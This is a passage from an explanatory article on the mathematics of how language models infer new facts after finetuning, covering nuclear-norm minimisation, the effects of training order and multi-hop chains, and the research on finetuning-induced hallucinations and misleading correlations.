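where the minimum runs over all ways of writing *W* as a product. The right-hand side is the nuclear norm, which is the sum of the table's singular values. Each singular value measures how strongly the table uses one independent pattern. If every row is a multiple of the same row, there is only one pattern and one singular value above zero. Keeping the nuclear norm small therefore encourages the network to reuse patterns.

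The following is a simplified illustration, not the network's actual table. It has a row for each person, and the training data fixes three of the four entries at 1:

| | Fact: lives in Paris | Implication: speaks French |
|---|---|---|
| Alice | 1 | 1 |
| Raul | 1 | x |

Here x = 1 means that the network infers that Raul speaks French, and x = 0 means that it doesn't. The two norms are

Frobenius norm = √(3 + x²),

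nuclear norm = √(3 + x² + 2|x − 1|).

| x | Frobenius norm | Nuclear norm |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.73 | 2.24 |
| 0.5 | 1.80 | 2.06 |
| 1 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 1.5 | 2.29 | 2.50 |

The Frobenius norm is smallest at x = 0, because any other value adds to the sum of squares. The nuclear norm is smallest at x = 1, where Raul's row matches Alice's and the table contains only one pattern. So the merged network leaves the entry at 0, while the factorised network fills it in.

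The calculation doesn't use the meaning of the columns. If the second column were "codes in Java", the norms would be the same and the factorised network would infer that Raul codes in Java.

### Why a few examples are enough

Suppose that *k* people in each group have both the fact and the implication in the training data, and *u* people have only the fact. Huang and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the smallest-norm solution for the factorised network gives each missing implication a margin of at least

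min(√(k/u), 1).

The merged network's margin over the other implications is 0. In the experiment with 80 people, *k* is 1 and *u* is 3, so the factorised network's margin is at least 0.58. With one complete example and 99 incomplete ones, it would be at least 0.10. Any positive margin ranks the right answer first, and the difference in probability increases as the weights grow.

Only the ratio of the two numbers matters, and a single complete example per group is enough for a positive margin. This fits the finding that large models learned arbitrary associations from four people per group. It also explains why a model could generalize a coincidence in a small finetuning set to everyone who shares the fact.

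For the factorised network, however, the researchers prove only that training approaches a solution that meets the standard conditions for being the smallest, not that it is the smallest. They expect that it is, based on a proof for problems with two possible answers. The theorem also assumes fixed attention and covers only one layer. It leaves out pretraining, so it can't explain why Qwen resisted some false associations and Gemma didn't.

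### The order in which the network learns the facts

Xu, Yan and Zhang (2026), in *Feature Resemblance*, extend the analysis to a one-layer network that also learns where to direct its attention. They treat the inference as an analogy. For example, if a chair and a sofa are both for resting, and a sofa is furniture, then a chair is probably furniture too. Like Huang and colleagues, they note that such an inference may be false, and they measure only whether the model makes it.

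They prove that the network makes the inference if it learns all the premises together, or if it learns what the two objects have in common before it learns the category. It fails if it learns that a sofa is furniture before it learns that a sofa is for resting, because nothing in training has made its internal numbers for the two objects similar by the time it learns the category. The proof assumes that the attention layer stops changing after the first stage, which makes it harder for the network to correct this later. But a GPT-2 model whose layers were all trained throughout on artificial data showed the same pattern, scoring 100% when it learned the category last and 0.7% when it learned the sofa's use last.

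The effect was weaker in pretrained models finetuned on statements in ordinary English:

| Order of training | Llama 3 1B | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Qwen 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All premises together | 73% | 85% | 84% |
| Category last | 86% | 72% | 75% |
| Shared feature last | 53% | 33% | 34% |

These models may already have learned that chairs are furniture, which could explain some of the correct answers in every row. That can't easily explain the differences between the rows, because each model started with the same knowledge every time. The results also agree with those of Feng and colleagues, whose OLMo model was worse at inferring consequences if it had learned them before the underlying facts.

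Xu and colleagues also study networks with many layers, but only ones whose layers are all linear. They prove that inputs with the same answer tend to become more alike from layer to layer, which suggests that the mechanism isn't limited to one layer.

### Chains of two new facts

Huang and colleagues' network never has to combine two newly learned facts, such as that Ann's mentor is Ben and that Ben's lawyer is Eve. In *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge*, Lin, Chen and Xu (2025) apply the same mathematics to combining such facts. They prove that a one-layer network can't do this if it is trained only on the separate facts, but can if the data also links each entity shared by two facts to itself, as in "Ben is Ben". Ma and colleagues later used similar statements to counter the reversal curse.

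The simplified table shows why this helps. The rows are now the words the network reads, and the columns are the answers:

| | Answer: Ben | Answer: Eve |
|---|---|---|
| Ann | 1 | x |
| Ben | y | 1 |

Without the extra statement, training fixes neither *x* nor *y*. The nuclear norm is 2 whether both are 0 or both are 1, so nothing favours the inference from Ann to Eve. Adding the statement "Ben is Ben" sets *y* to 1. The problem is then the same as with Alice and Raul, and the norm is smallest at *x* = 1.

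This may partly explain why Balesni and colleagues could not get models to combine two invented facts, since their data had no such statements. But Lin and colleagues also found that pretrained models can already repeat a given word, which they consider a form of the same link. If they are right, a missing link can't be the whole explanation.

The solution is also a shortcut, because the network connects Ann directly to Eve without looking up Ben first. In small models of several modern designs, accuracy fell steadily as the number of such chains per person rose from one to nine. Stronger weight decay or smaller starting weights restored much of the lost accuracy in GPT-2.

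Lin and colleagues looked for the same shortcut in larger pretrained models by finetuning them on single facts, then testing them on questions with the first relation removed. For example, they prompted a model for the city where "the novel" was born, without mentioning its author. Models that had learned to answer the full question also became more likely to give the right city after the shortened prompt. This is consistent with a direct link from the novel to the city, but the models could also have supplied the missing author.

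### Other false answers after finetuning

Finetuning can also make a model less accurate on facts it already knew. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, finetuned Qwen 2.5 1.5B on 8,000 facts it knew and 8,000 it didn't, then tested it on other facts it had known beforehand. As the model learned the new facts, its accuracy on this test fell by about 15 percentage points from its peak of 93%. There was no such decline when the finetuning data contained only known facts.

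The cause seems to be overlap between new and old names. After learning that an invented city called Bergadena is in Greece, the model made mistakes about real cities such as Milan. When the researchers replaced the invented names with random codes, the model forgot almost nothing, even after learning a million new facts. Shared internal representations therefore seem to cause these errors too. Here they corrupt an old fact, whereas in Huang and colleagues' experiments they produce a new claim about a person the model has just learned about.

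Kaplan and colleagues reduced the loss to about two points by penalising the model when its predictions moved too far from those of an earlier copy of itself, and the model could still learn the new facts. The penalty might not prevent false inferences about new people, because the earlier copy has no correct knowledge of them to preserve.

False inferences may also be hard to detect. *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025) reports that misleading correlations in the training data make models give false answers with high confidence. Finetuning models to refuse questions they can't answer stopped working when the correlations were strong, and classifiers trained on the models' internal states failed to identify the false answers. The paper also proves that, within a simplified class of models, any model that generalises well must rely on such correlations. A model in this class can avoid them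 by memorising its training data, which makes false answers easy to detect, but then it doesn't generalise.
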